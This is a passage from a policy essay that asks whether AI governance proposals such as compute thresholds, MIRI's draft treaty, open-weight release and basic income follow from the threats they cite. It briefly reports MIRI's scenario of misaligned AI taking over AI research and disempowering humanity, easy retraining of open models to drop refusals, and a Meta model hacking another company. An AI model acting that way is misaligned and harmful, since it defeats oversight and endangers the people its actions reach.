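The two lines of work soon converged on the "know your customer" rule for cloud companies. Researchers recommended it partly because a Chinese company barred from buying chips could rent them instead, and the 2023 US executive order on AI included it among its safety measures. Heim had helped propose it, so the same specialists were offering one tool for both trade policy and AI safety, as members of an instrument constituency would. But the rule does help with both, since a government can't enforce either kind of limit without knowing who is training large models.

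### Choosing a number

To limit compute, regulators have to set a numerical threshold, usually for the floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that speed, 10,000 A100s would take just over five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP and about a year to reach 10^26.

The 2023 order required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they were protecting it from theft and the results of their safety tests. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that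 in practice a developer above the threshold will spend a lot of time dealing with government agencies.

Hooker writes in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that neither government explained why it chose its threshold. Heim and Koessler offer a likely explanation by comparing the thresholds with the models of the time. By July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above the American threshold of 10^26, so the American rule would apply only to future models. The European rule already covered a handful of the most capable models.

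Cost probably mattered too. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), which discussed licensing, suggested in its November 2023 revision exempting models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Training at that scale would cost around $100 million in compute alone, so the exemption would protect small companies and academics. The revision came out after the executive order and can't have influenced it, but it shows that people in the field were using the threshold to decide which developers to regulate, without knowing at what scale a model becomes dangerous.

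The order did include one threshold designed for a particular threat. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, it set the threshold at 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. Heim and Koessler doubt that a compute threshold makes sense even here, because researchers know little about how the models' abilities grow with compute.

Hooker went further and argued that thresholds were "likely to fail to mitigate risk". Developers can make a model more capable by using better data, or by letting it do more computing when it answers a question, which a limit on training doesn't count. Small models were also overtaking large ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. This example is weaker than it looks, because a small model can be trained for longer, using more compute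 than its size suggests. Hooker recommended adjusting the threshold each year to the range of new models and using an index that combines several measures of risk. She also recommended that governments state clearly which risks they have in mind.

Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, an AI company, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* turned the essay into advice for policymakers. But it isn't clear that Cohere would gain from the advice. A company that specialises in smaller models might do better under a fixed threshold that exempts those models than under an index that measures their capabilities.

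Heim and Koessler replied that a compute threshold should only be a first filter. Tests of a model's abilities are a better guide to risk, but nobody can run them before the model exists, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training begins. They argue that regulators should use the threshold to choose which models to test, and the test results to decide what the developer has to do. This answers much of Hooker's criticism, but only if regulators keep updating the threshold.

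Thresholds have had mixed success since then. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on taking office, as the Institute for Law & AI notes in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a state bill that also set a threshold. The European threshold has survived, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still gave it as 10^25 in October. But the technical objections have become stronger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, or adapt an existing model for less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train it. Anthropic's 2026 framework adds tests of revenue and research spending to a compute threshold, which helps to identify large companies but not dangerous models.

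### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Most supporters of thresholds want to know who is training large models, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants to stop the training. MIRI has changed its remedy twice. Longterm Wiki reports that it was founded to speed up AI development, but changed direction in 2005 after Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, became worried about superintelligent AI. For most of the next two decades it worked on technical alignment, the problem of building AI that reliably does what people intend.

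In 2024 MIRI made public communication and policy its priority instead. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that the institute had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier development for a very long time. A month later, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) set out the new objective of convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

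This is a hard case for the solution-first account. If expertise determined its remedy, MIRI should have kept recommending alignment research, perhaps paid for by governments or required by law. Instead it said that its main research programme had "largely failed". Its staff also had to learn a different kind of work, and one commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* wondered whether people hired for their technical knowledge could make the change. The new strategy didn't promise an easy income either, since *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* described reserves for about two years and uncertain funding after that.

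A defender of the solution-first account could reply that an organisation whose research has failed needs something else to do. By 2024 politicians were taking AI risk more seriously, so policy was an obvious choice. This may well explain the timing, and MIRI's own second reason was partly political. But an organisation that mainly wanted a role in policy would probably have chosen proposals politicians were likely to adopt, such as testing or transparency, whereas MIRI's own researchers admit there is no political will for the halt it demands.

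Yudkowsky's fear of superintelligent AI is a better candidate for a prior commitment, since it is much older than the call for a halt, but it is a belief about the threat rather than a solution. For years it led MIRI to recommend research. MIRI called for a halt only after deciding that the research wouldn't succeed in time, as the problem-first account predicts.

### What the draft treaty would ban

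In November 2025 four MIRI researchers published the treaty text mentioned earlier, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They start by arguing that developers produce a model's behaviour through automated training rather than writing it by hand, and can't reliably inspect the result or give it a chosen goal. Models are also getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks. If AI then takes over AI research, it could become far more capable than people within months or a few years, and an AI with the wrong goals could permanently disempower humanity.

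The treaty would apply before anyone trains such a system. Its caps on training compute are much lower than the governments' thresholds, and training above the higher cap would be illegal.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 | Developer reports to the government |
| US order, mainly biological data | 10^23 | Developer reports to the government |
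| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Developer evaluates the model and reduces risks |
| MIRI draft, lower cap | 10^22 | Developer needs approval and monitoring |
| MIRI draft, upper cap | 10^24 | Ban on training |

The draft would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. The United States and China would lead the agreement and check each other's compliance.

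The researchers admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, so their cap is no more exact than the American or European number. But they explain that they would rather lose some useful AI by setting it too low than risk extinction by setting it too high. They therefore set it below the training compute of models that already existed, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

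The treaty's ban on some AI research, its least popular part, is the best evidence that the proposal was worked out from the threat. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a training run at the legal limit of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that needs 243 times as much compute today, or about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the cap would fail even if everyone obeyed it. Someone who merely liked the idea of counting chips could have left out the research ban, and the treaty would have won support more easily.

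The researchers also compare the treaty with alternatives, including waiting, building defences and using AI to solve alignment. They describe what would let governments lift the restrictions, such as an alignment field with a record of success over many years. These complete the derivation, but its weakest step is the claim that developers won't solve alignment before they build superintelligence, which the researchers say they will not fully defend. The case for the treaty depends on that claim, so someone who expects alignment to be fairly easy could accept everything else and still reject a halt that might last for decades.

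*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already proposed banning AI systems above an agreed amount of compute, and the methods for tracking chips came from earlier work on compute governance. MIRI seems to have decided it wanted a halt and then looked for existing tools that could enforce one.

MIRI's researchers do make one argument like those of the mass transit advocates. They say a halt would also help with unemployment, international instability and the misuse of AI, so people who aren't worried about misalignment might support it too. But misalignment remains their main reason, and it is hard to see why anyone would design a decades-long ban on research just to protect jobs.

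### Campaigns against data centres

A much larger movement wants to stop people building data centres, which would also limit compute. Three quarters of Americans surveyed in August 2026 opposed data centres, up from 42 per cent a year earlier, according to *The Fight Against Data Centers Is Bringing Americans Together* (Kolhatkar, 2026). *The data center backlash that’s uniting America* (Otchere, 2026) reported that New York had passed a statewide moratorium by July.

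Some local bans follow directly from a problem other than dangerous AI. In *My town passed a data center moratorium. Yours can, too*, Jeffery (2026), the mayor of Lochbuie, Colorado, explains that the town banned new AI data centres for five years because residents were worried about its water supply. Data centres can use a great deal of water for cooling, so a town that is short of water has good reason to refuse one, whether or not it would be used for AI.

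The national campaign gives more reasons for the same remedy. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would pause construction nationwide. Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, an appeal by an environmental group, supports the act, citing electricity bills, water, fossil fuels, the climate and "unregulated AI". MoveOn's *Fight back and ban construction of AI data centers*, a petition by the campaign group Demand Progress, adds billionaires' profits to these reasons. Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) openly presents the issue as a way for Democrats to win seats in the midterm elections.

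For an environmental group that already campaigned on water and climate, AI looks like a new argument for a pause on data centre construction that it would want anyway. Such a pause is also poorly suited to AI risk, because developers could keep training larger models in the data centres they already have or build new ones abroad. MIRI's treaty deals with both by monitoring existing chips and including other countries.

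The movement may not have a single origin, however. Residents worried about their wells, their electricity bills or losing their jobs to AI could each have reached the same demand separately. Suppose a company offers to build a data centre that recycles its water and runs on its own solar panels. Only the people worried about AI should still object. If nearly everyone remained opposed and looked for new reasons, that would be good evidence that they had chosen the ban before their reasons for it.

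### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic moved in the opposite direction from MIRI. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched levels of AI capability with the safeguards each would need. The policy required Anthropic "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. This requirement applied even if Anthropic's competitors didn't pause.

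On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released a third version of the policy without that promise. The company said the industry hadn't reached the agreement about risks that Anthropic had hoped for. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes a company statement that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy relies more on published risk reports and outside review.

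Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes outsiders who concluded that safety promises from any AI company are worthless. Many now expected Anthropic to make some effort, but nothing that would seriously interfere with its business. He also asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

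The timing supports the critics. Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause without claiming that AI had become less dangerous. Within two months it announced Mythos, and by June Amodei was saying that the risks had arrived. The danger was growing, so the change followed the competition more closely than the threat. Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise, and could have foreseen that they might not stop.

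But Anthropic's argument is about how the harm would happen, and MIRI accepts much of it. MIRI's researchers write that if only cautious developers stop, the others will continue, and they estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They conclude that everyone must stop together. If Anthropic believed this argument, it should have asked for rules that could stop every developer. Four months later, it did propose giving the government power to block releases, including Anthropic's.

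That is reasonable evidence of consistency, but a rule for everyone would also harm Anthropic less than pausing alone, so its argument and its commercial interest both favoured the change. The original promise could have helped to show which of the two guided Anthropic, because the company would have had to keep it while its competitors went on training.

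## Open release of model weights

Limits on computing power do little about a powerful model once its developer has published the weights, which the developer can't take back. Supporters of open release still think it makes AI safer. On 24 July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations argued in an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that outsiders can examine an open model and find its faults, that wide release keeps advanced AI out of the hands of a few companies, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'.

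The signers compared open weights to the open-source software of the 1980s. Each of their arguments is much older than the models, so how well those arguments apply to the models depends largely on how closely trained weights resemble software.

### What carries over from source code

Richard Stallman started the free software movement in 1983 to promote users' freedom. He wanted people to be able to run, study, change and share programs, so that they controlled their own computers instead of depending on the company that wrote the software. The argument that open code is more secure became popular in the late 1990s, when the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Cryptographers had a related rule from 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key.

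The argument about inspection applies only partly to model weights. Nobody can read the 816 billion parameters of Meta's Muse Spark Open the way a programmer reads source code to find the line that causes a fault. Researchers can still experiment on the weights without the developer's permission, for example by retraining the model or measuring what happens inside it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

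Repairs carry over much less well from open-source software to open model weights. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source web server, the maintainers publish a fix, and the server's owners install it because the flaw endangers them. A model that helps with cyberattacks mainly endangers people other than those running it. Its developer can publish a safer version, but an attacker has no reason to switch to it. An attacker can also retrain a safe model to comply with harmful requests. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that researchers have found this surprisingly easy.

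Stallman's own argument, about control, is stronger. Someone who has the weights can keep using the model if the developer raises its prices or closes their account, and Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, told MIT Technology Review that preventing a concentration of power was the clearest argument for open models. But the weights only let people run and adapt today's model, not train the next one, so they still depend on a few companies to keep publishing weights, usually without the training data.

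The argument about defenders comes from security practice, where researchers publish attack tools so that people can test their own systems. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg imagines one person with superhuman hacking skills who could break into almost anything. He argues that if everyone had the same skills, people would fix the weaknesses and all systems would become more secure. He points out that Hugging Face used open models to patch vulnerabilities when it dealt with its security incident.

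Dario Amodei had already answered this argument in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He agreed with the July letter that open weights increase access and competition, but thought they were at least as likely to help attackers as defenders. He worried most about biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Zuckerberg's argument works if defenders can respond about as fast as attackers can act. That may be true of a company patching its own website, but is less likely for a hospital with old equipment and much less likely for a pandemic.

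### OpenAI closes its models and opens two

*Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quotes a December 2015 interview in which Altman said that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. He expected "many, many AIs" to stop the occasional bad actor, and thought a single dominant AI was more dangerous. OpenAI was then a new non-profit competing with Google for researchers.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied that this made sense only if AI improved gradually and did what its users wanted. If AI could improve suddenly and was hard to control, publishing it would let the least careful developer use everyone else's work. Alexander also couldn't tell which future OpenAI's founders were trying to prevent. Nine months before the interview, Altman had warned that a superhuman system might act unpredictably, and giving everyone a copy does little to reduce that risk.

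OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever addressed this objection in a January 2016 email, after someone sent the essay to Elon Musk, OpenAI's co-chair. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". For the time being he favoured sharing everything, because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI published the email in 2024, during a dispute with Musk.

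This is better evidence than anything OpenAI said publicly, since Sutskever wrote it privately, years before the company had a model to sell. It suggests that OpenAI's later withdrawal from openness did follow partly from a threat analysis, and that its original openness followed partly from a need to hire people.

OpenAI first withheld a model in February 2019, when it kept back the largest version of GPT-2, a text-generating program, because people might use it to produce misleading articles or spam. It released smaller versions first and published the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then it had set up a for-profit arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. In 2020 it offered the next model, GPT-3, only as a paid service. OpenAI said that the income would pay for research and that it could cut off customers who misused the model.

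Both reasons were probably genuine, but GPT-3 had no equivalent of the evidence that had led OpenAI to release GPT-2. A company that withholds a model for safety should be able to say what would make it safe to publish, but OpenAI could continue selling access without saying this.

OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 on 5 August 2025, Yang reports in *American AI Companies Open Up To Counter China*. To test the larger one, OpenAI had retrained it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and reported that it still stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. That result explains why OpenAI thought it could publish the models, but competition better explains why it wanted to. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open model that January, after which Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. OpenAI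 also gave up little by publishing, because two days later it launched GPT-5, a more capable model that it kept closed.

### Meta's changes of policy

Zuckerberg made his best-known case for open release in July 2024, when Meta published Llama 3.1. He argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and that large institutions with more computing power could restrain bad actors. He also gave business reasons. Meta didn't sell access to its models, so it lost little by giving them away, and it didn't want to depend on a competitor's AI as it had depended on Apple's phones.

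If those reasons mattered, Meta should have become less open once it wanted to charge for models.

| Date | What Meta did | What it said about safety | Its business at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Published Llama 3.1 | Open models are easier to examine | Didn't sell access to models |
| July 2025 | Said it would be "careful about what we choose to open source" | Superintelligence raises new safety concerns | Llama had disappointed, and Meta was building a new research team |
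| April 2026 | Kept Muse Spark closed | Publishing the weights could be unsafe | Wanted models it could charge for |
| August 2026 | Published Muse Glimmer, a small model, and promised a version of Muse Spark | Concentrated power is the greater danger | Under growing pressure from Chinese open models |
| October 2026 | Published Muse Spark Open | Extra safety training, and the model met Meta's thresholds | Had just released a stronger model, Muse Wonder |

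The qualification in 2025 came in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, where Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was now in sight. That is a reasonable safety argument for more caution. But Meta had also started to prioritise proprietary models it could charge for, according to The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026). The prediction from his 2024 reasons therefore came true, but we would expect the same change if safety were the motive.

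Meta had withheld Muse Spark's weights over safety, but its return to open release in August 2026 is harder to explain that way. AI had become more dangerous since April, and Meta's own model had hacked another company days before Zuckerberg's essay appeared (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* connects the return to growing pressure from Chinese open models. Zuckerberg also complained that American rules gave foreign developers an advantage (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*).

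Meta could reply that it had planned this all along. Fortune (2026) reported that when Meta released the closed Muse Spark in April, it said it hoped to open later versions. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the additional safety training for the October release. A careful developer might well keep a new model closed, study it for six months and then publish a safer version. But a company that wanted to sell its best model and give away its second best would do much the same. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) mentions that Meta describes Muse Spark Open as weaker than Muse Wonder, which fits both explanations.

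Zuckerberg's 2026 essay looks more like a standing solution than Meta's release decisions do. He recommends distributing AI widely to address job losses, cyberattacks, government tyranny, foreign competition and loss of control over AI. He also writes that Meta has focused on "putting power in people's hands" since it was founded. The main exception is biology, where he proposes controlling physical materials and approving new treatments faster, and says Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples appear.

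His argument also doesn't require open weights. Meta could distribute AI to billions of people through a free service while keeping the weights secret, and much of the essay is about doing so. PPC Land points out that he never mentions advertising, which earned Meta $59.36 billion in one quarter. Open weights would add independence from Meta, the part of the balance of power that a free service doesn't provide.

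### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to decide about open release without starting from a preference for openness or secrecy. They asked about marginal risk, the extra danger from an open model compared with what people could already do using closed models, search engines and other tools. The analysis has six steps:

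1. Identify who might misuse the model, and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies of misuse often skipped some of these steps. They saw little sign that open models had added much to the danger from automated searches for software vulnerabilities, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They did see added danger from sexual images made without the subject's consent, because open image generators had made these easier to produce.

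The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) applied the same idea in its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It concluded that the evidence didn't justify restricting open weights at that time, but it didn't rule out later restrictions. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and prepare to act on it. NTIA's position is much closer to a derivation than either company's statements, because NTIA specified what kind of finding should change the policy.

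By 2026 the evidence on cyberattacks had changed. Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April, could write working exploits for the vulnerabilities it found, without human guidance. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that gap stayed the same, open models would match Mythos between August and November. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and in late September Anthropic warned that it posed a major risk of cyberattacks. Anthropic sells a competing model, but the institute doesn't, and its July estimate also suggested that open models would be this capable by about then.

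So the reassuring 2024 finding about software vulnerabilities is out of date. The six-step method behind it still applies, but someone who repeated it now would get a more worrying answer.

The method can miss risk that builds up when developers release models one after another. Suppose the best open model gives a novice a 10 per cent chance of carrying out an attack, and each new model raises that chance by two percentage points. Every developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little, but after ten releases the chance has risen to 30 per cent.

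Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how one developer dealt with this problem. The company, which also sells a service for customising models, had published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It ran its own tests, gave Inkling to four outside organisations, and retrained the models to see how dangerous they could become. It concluded that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. It called such a finding "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether its models made harmful abilities easier to use.

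The comparison is also harder for governments because it depends on whose releases they take as given. An American company can say that a dangerous ability is already available from China, and a Chinese company can say the same about an American release. Each may be right about its own model, but a government that could limit both releases would have to compare them with a world in which neither had happened.

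Marginal risk also suggests delaying publication, a compromise that both sides tend to neglect. While a new ability exists only in closed models, defenders can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equivalent. Thinking Machines Lab suggests opening access in stages, starting with monitored use and vetted defenders. Four to seven months may be enough to repair a web browser, but not to replace the control system of a power station. The right delay therefore depends on the threat, as the problem-first account would require.

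### Who gains from open and closed models

Most of the companies behind the July letter would gain from open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run their own models, and Microsoft rents out computing power. A later copy of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 signatories, including many start-ups that would otherwise have to pay for a closed model.

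The list also includes EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Neither depends on selling chips, but both were committed to openness long before the letter. Academics have a professional reason to want weights released, since they need them for experiments. Support from these groups makes it hard to dismiss open release as a commercial tactic, but it doesn't show that anyone arrived at the proposal by starting from the danger. The digital rights group Fight for the Future also supports open-source AI, but distinguishes that cause from Meta's interests.

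Seger's position is more informative, because it depends on how dangerous a model is. In 2023, while making the case for preventing concentrated power, she and her co-authors argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some future models might be too risky to publish. They looked for other ways to get the benefits of publishing, such as giving researchers special access, which someone attached to openness itself would have had little reason to do.

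The Chinese developers who now lead in open weights show that companies can choose open release without a safety argument. Publishing a model attracts foreign customers who might not trust a service run from China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that open source was more a matter of culture than of business, and that it earned the company respect. If Chinese companies would publish anyway, the safety case for American open models becomes partly a case for competing with them, which is how Hedlin presents it.

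Closed developers deserve the same suspicion. OpenAI and Anthropic both warned policymakers about powerful open models in July 2026, and both earn their money from closed ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said that closer scrutiny of open weights could amount to regulatory capture. But Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that within days OpenAI and Google had signed the letter, and Anthropic was the only frontier developer that had declined. All three depend on selling closed models, so that interest alone can't explain why only Anthropic declined. Signing also required little of the companies, since the letter asked governments not to restrict open weights and didn't ask signers to publish any.

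Amodei denied wanting to protect Anthropic's business. He opposed banning American companies from using Chinese open models, arguing that criminals and hostile governments would ignore the ban. A ban would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors, so his opposition is decent evidence that he was thinking about the threat.

The measures Amodei did support would still help Anthropic. He wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against companies that train their models on an industrial scale using the outputs of stronger ones, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. The first two would slow Chinese competitors. The tests would apply to Anthropic as well, but they would be harder to pass for an open model, because its developer can't rely on monitoring users or closing accounts. This disadvantage comes from the danger being tested for, and Amodei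 wanted to use the test results to determine whether open models were riskier. He also accepted that testing would have to be global to work, so it depends on China agreeing to test the models its companies give away.

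## Basic income and shared AI wealth

Open release would give people AI models, whereas basic income would give them money in case AI takes their jobs or pushes down their pay. The debate often mixes together four proposals:

- A universal basic income pays everyone the same regular sum, whether or not they work and however much they earn.
- A negative income tax guarantees a minimum and withdraws it as earnings rise. With a guarantee of $12,000 a year and a withdrawal rate of 50 per cent, someone who earns $10,000 receives $7,000, and someone who earns $24,000 receives nothing.
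- A public wealth fund owns shares or other assets for the whole population and can pay everyone a dividend, as Alaska does with its oil money.
- A share of compute gives each person some AI computing power to use, sell or give away.

All four proposals respond to an economic danger. When a company replaces a clerk with software, the clerk loses a wage, and the remaining clerks lose bargaining power because the company could replace them too. The savings go to whoever owns the software, or those who "own the robots", as Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* puts it. Each proposal would return some of that money, but none would make a cyberattack, an engineered virus or a loss of control over AI less likely.

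Basic income also replaces lost wages better than it replaces lost bargaining power. Today, someone with an extra $1,000 a month can hold out longer for a decent job, so an employer who is short of staff may have to pay more. If AI can do the work, the employer loses nothing when they turn the job down. People would then depend on the government to keep paying them, and could no longer pressure it by going on strike.

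### From land to automation

Thomas Paine proposed something similar in 1797. He wanted to give everyone a lump sum at 21 and a yearly pension from 50, as compensation for the private ownership of land that had once belonged to everybody. In 1962 the economist Milton Friedman recommended a negative income tax as a simpler way to relieve poverty than existing welfare programmes.

Automation became a reason for a basic income in March 1964, when a group of activists, economists and scientists sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They argued that computers and automatic machines would soon produce almost unlimited goods with very little human labour. Since most people got their income from a job, they asked the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

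The memorandum's remedy followed from its threat analysis, but the rise in unemployment it predicted didn't happen. US unemployment fell from about 5 per cent in 1964 to 3.5 per cent in 1969. Interest in a guaranteed income grew anyway. More than 1,000 economists petitioned for one in 1968, and President Nixon proposed a limited version the next year as a welfare reform. The government also ran four trials of a negative income tax between 1968 and 1980. Support for the remedy seems to have outlasted the problem it was meant to solve, although many of the economists had always been worried about poverty and had never relied on the forecast about machines.

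Others wanted a basic income to free people from having to work. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs argued that people are free only if they can afford to turn down a job. In 1986 he helped found a network of academics and campaigners, now the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), which kept the idea in circulation when few governments were interested. Its members disagreed about much else, as members of an instrument constituency often do. Some conservatives also liked the idea because, as Inverse explains, a simple payment would take far fewer officials to administer.

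Basic income was becoming popular again by the summer of 2015, when Finland and several Dutch cities were planning trials, according to Business Insider's *The inside story of one man's mission to give Americans unconditional free*. Sam Altman announced his own project six months later, and BIEN (2016) advertised the project's research job to its readers.

### Altman's versions

In *Basic Income*, Altman (2016) expected technology to eliminate traditional jobs and create enormous wealth, leading eventually to some kind of national basic income. He also complained about welfare bureaucracy, hoped to eliminate poverty, called a guaranteed income essential for equal opportunity, and objected to using the fear of hunger to make people work. Four of these five reasons do not depend on AI taking anyone's job. Fortune (2016) reported that when his team planned a small pilot in Oakland that May,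 it said it hoped basic income would promote freedom.

Altman admitted that there was little evidence about how a basic income would work, and he offered to pay for a study. He would have had less reason to do so if he had already made up his mind.

Altman soon changed the proposal. In *American Equity*, published in November 2017, he suggested giving every adult citizen a yearly share of US gross domestic product (GDP). Each person would get a few hundred dollars at first, and the payments would eventually total 10 to 20 per cent of GDP. He thought this would cushion the effects of automation, but his main argument was that people who owned a share in the country would all want it to succeed.

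His 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, depended much more on AI. He predicted that AI would push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero, while companies and land became more valuable. He therefore proposed a yearly tax of 2.5 per cent on the value of large companies, paid in shares, and on the value of private land. A fund would distribute the proceeds. He estimated that every American adult could receive $13,500 a year within about a decade, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman*.

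Here Altman comes closest to fully deriving his proposal from the problem, because he identified where the money would go when wages fell and proposed to tax it there. At a seminar recorded in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), the tax economist William Gale agreed with him that income tax would be a poor source of extra revenue, since it falls increasingly on labour. Gale's main worry was that people would move their money into assets that are harder to tax.

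Altman told the same seminar that he was "well out of" his depth on policy and that listeners should take his technological predictions more seriously than his policy views. He said he didn't believe in "paternalistic institutions deciding what people need". He had made similar complaints about welfare in 2016 and 2017, so his preference for giving people money or shares rather than services probably came more from his view of government than from anything about AI.

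In 2024 Sam Altman suggested paying people in computing power, with everyone getting "a slice of GPT-7's compute" (Business Insider, *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*). This is harder to derive from the threat of job loss. Someone who has lost a job needs to pay the rent, so they would have to sell their slice, and Altman (2025) estimated that the price of a given level of AI was falling tenfold every year. The idea suits OpenAI's business better, since GPT-7 would be its product.

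### OpenAI's industrial policy

OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* on 6 April 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026), it recommended a public wealth fund, safety nets that respond quickly, and faster construction of the electricity grid. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also wanted to move taxes from wages to company profits and capital gains, and raised the possibility of taxing automated labour. Gale had already called Bill Gates's similar proposal for a "robot tax" a really bad idea, arguing that a washing machine is also a labour-saving robot.

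The safety nets are the part of OpenAI's proposal that follows most clearly from the threat, because OpenAI said what evidence should start and end them. *Welcome to the Machine* (Crews, 2026) explains that the government would measure how badly AI was disrupting work and, if the disruption passed a set threshold, expand unemployment benefits, cash assistance, wage insurance and training. It would withdraw the extra help once conditions improved. Crews, who works for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, doubts that governments would ever do so.

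The public wealth fund has no such trigger. Three weeks after the paper came out, Altman said he no longer believed in basic income as much as he once did. Weeks quotes him in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* as preferring "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". He had a reasonable argument that if AI moves income from workers to owners, a share of ownership will grow with the problem, while a fixed payment won't. He had also begun to prefer shares in 2017, before OpenAI had anything to sell, so the company's interests can't fully explain the change.

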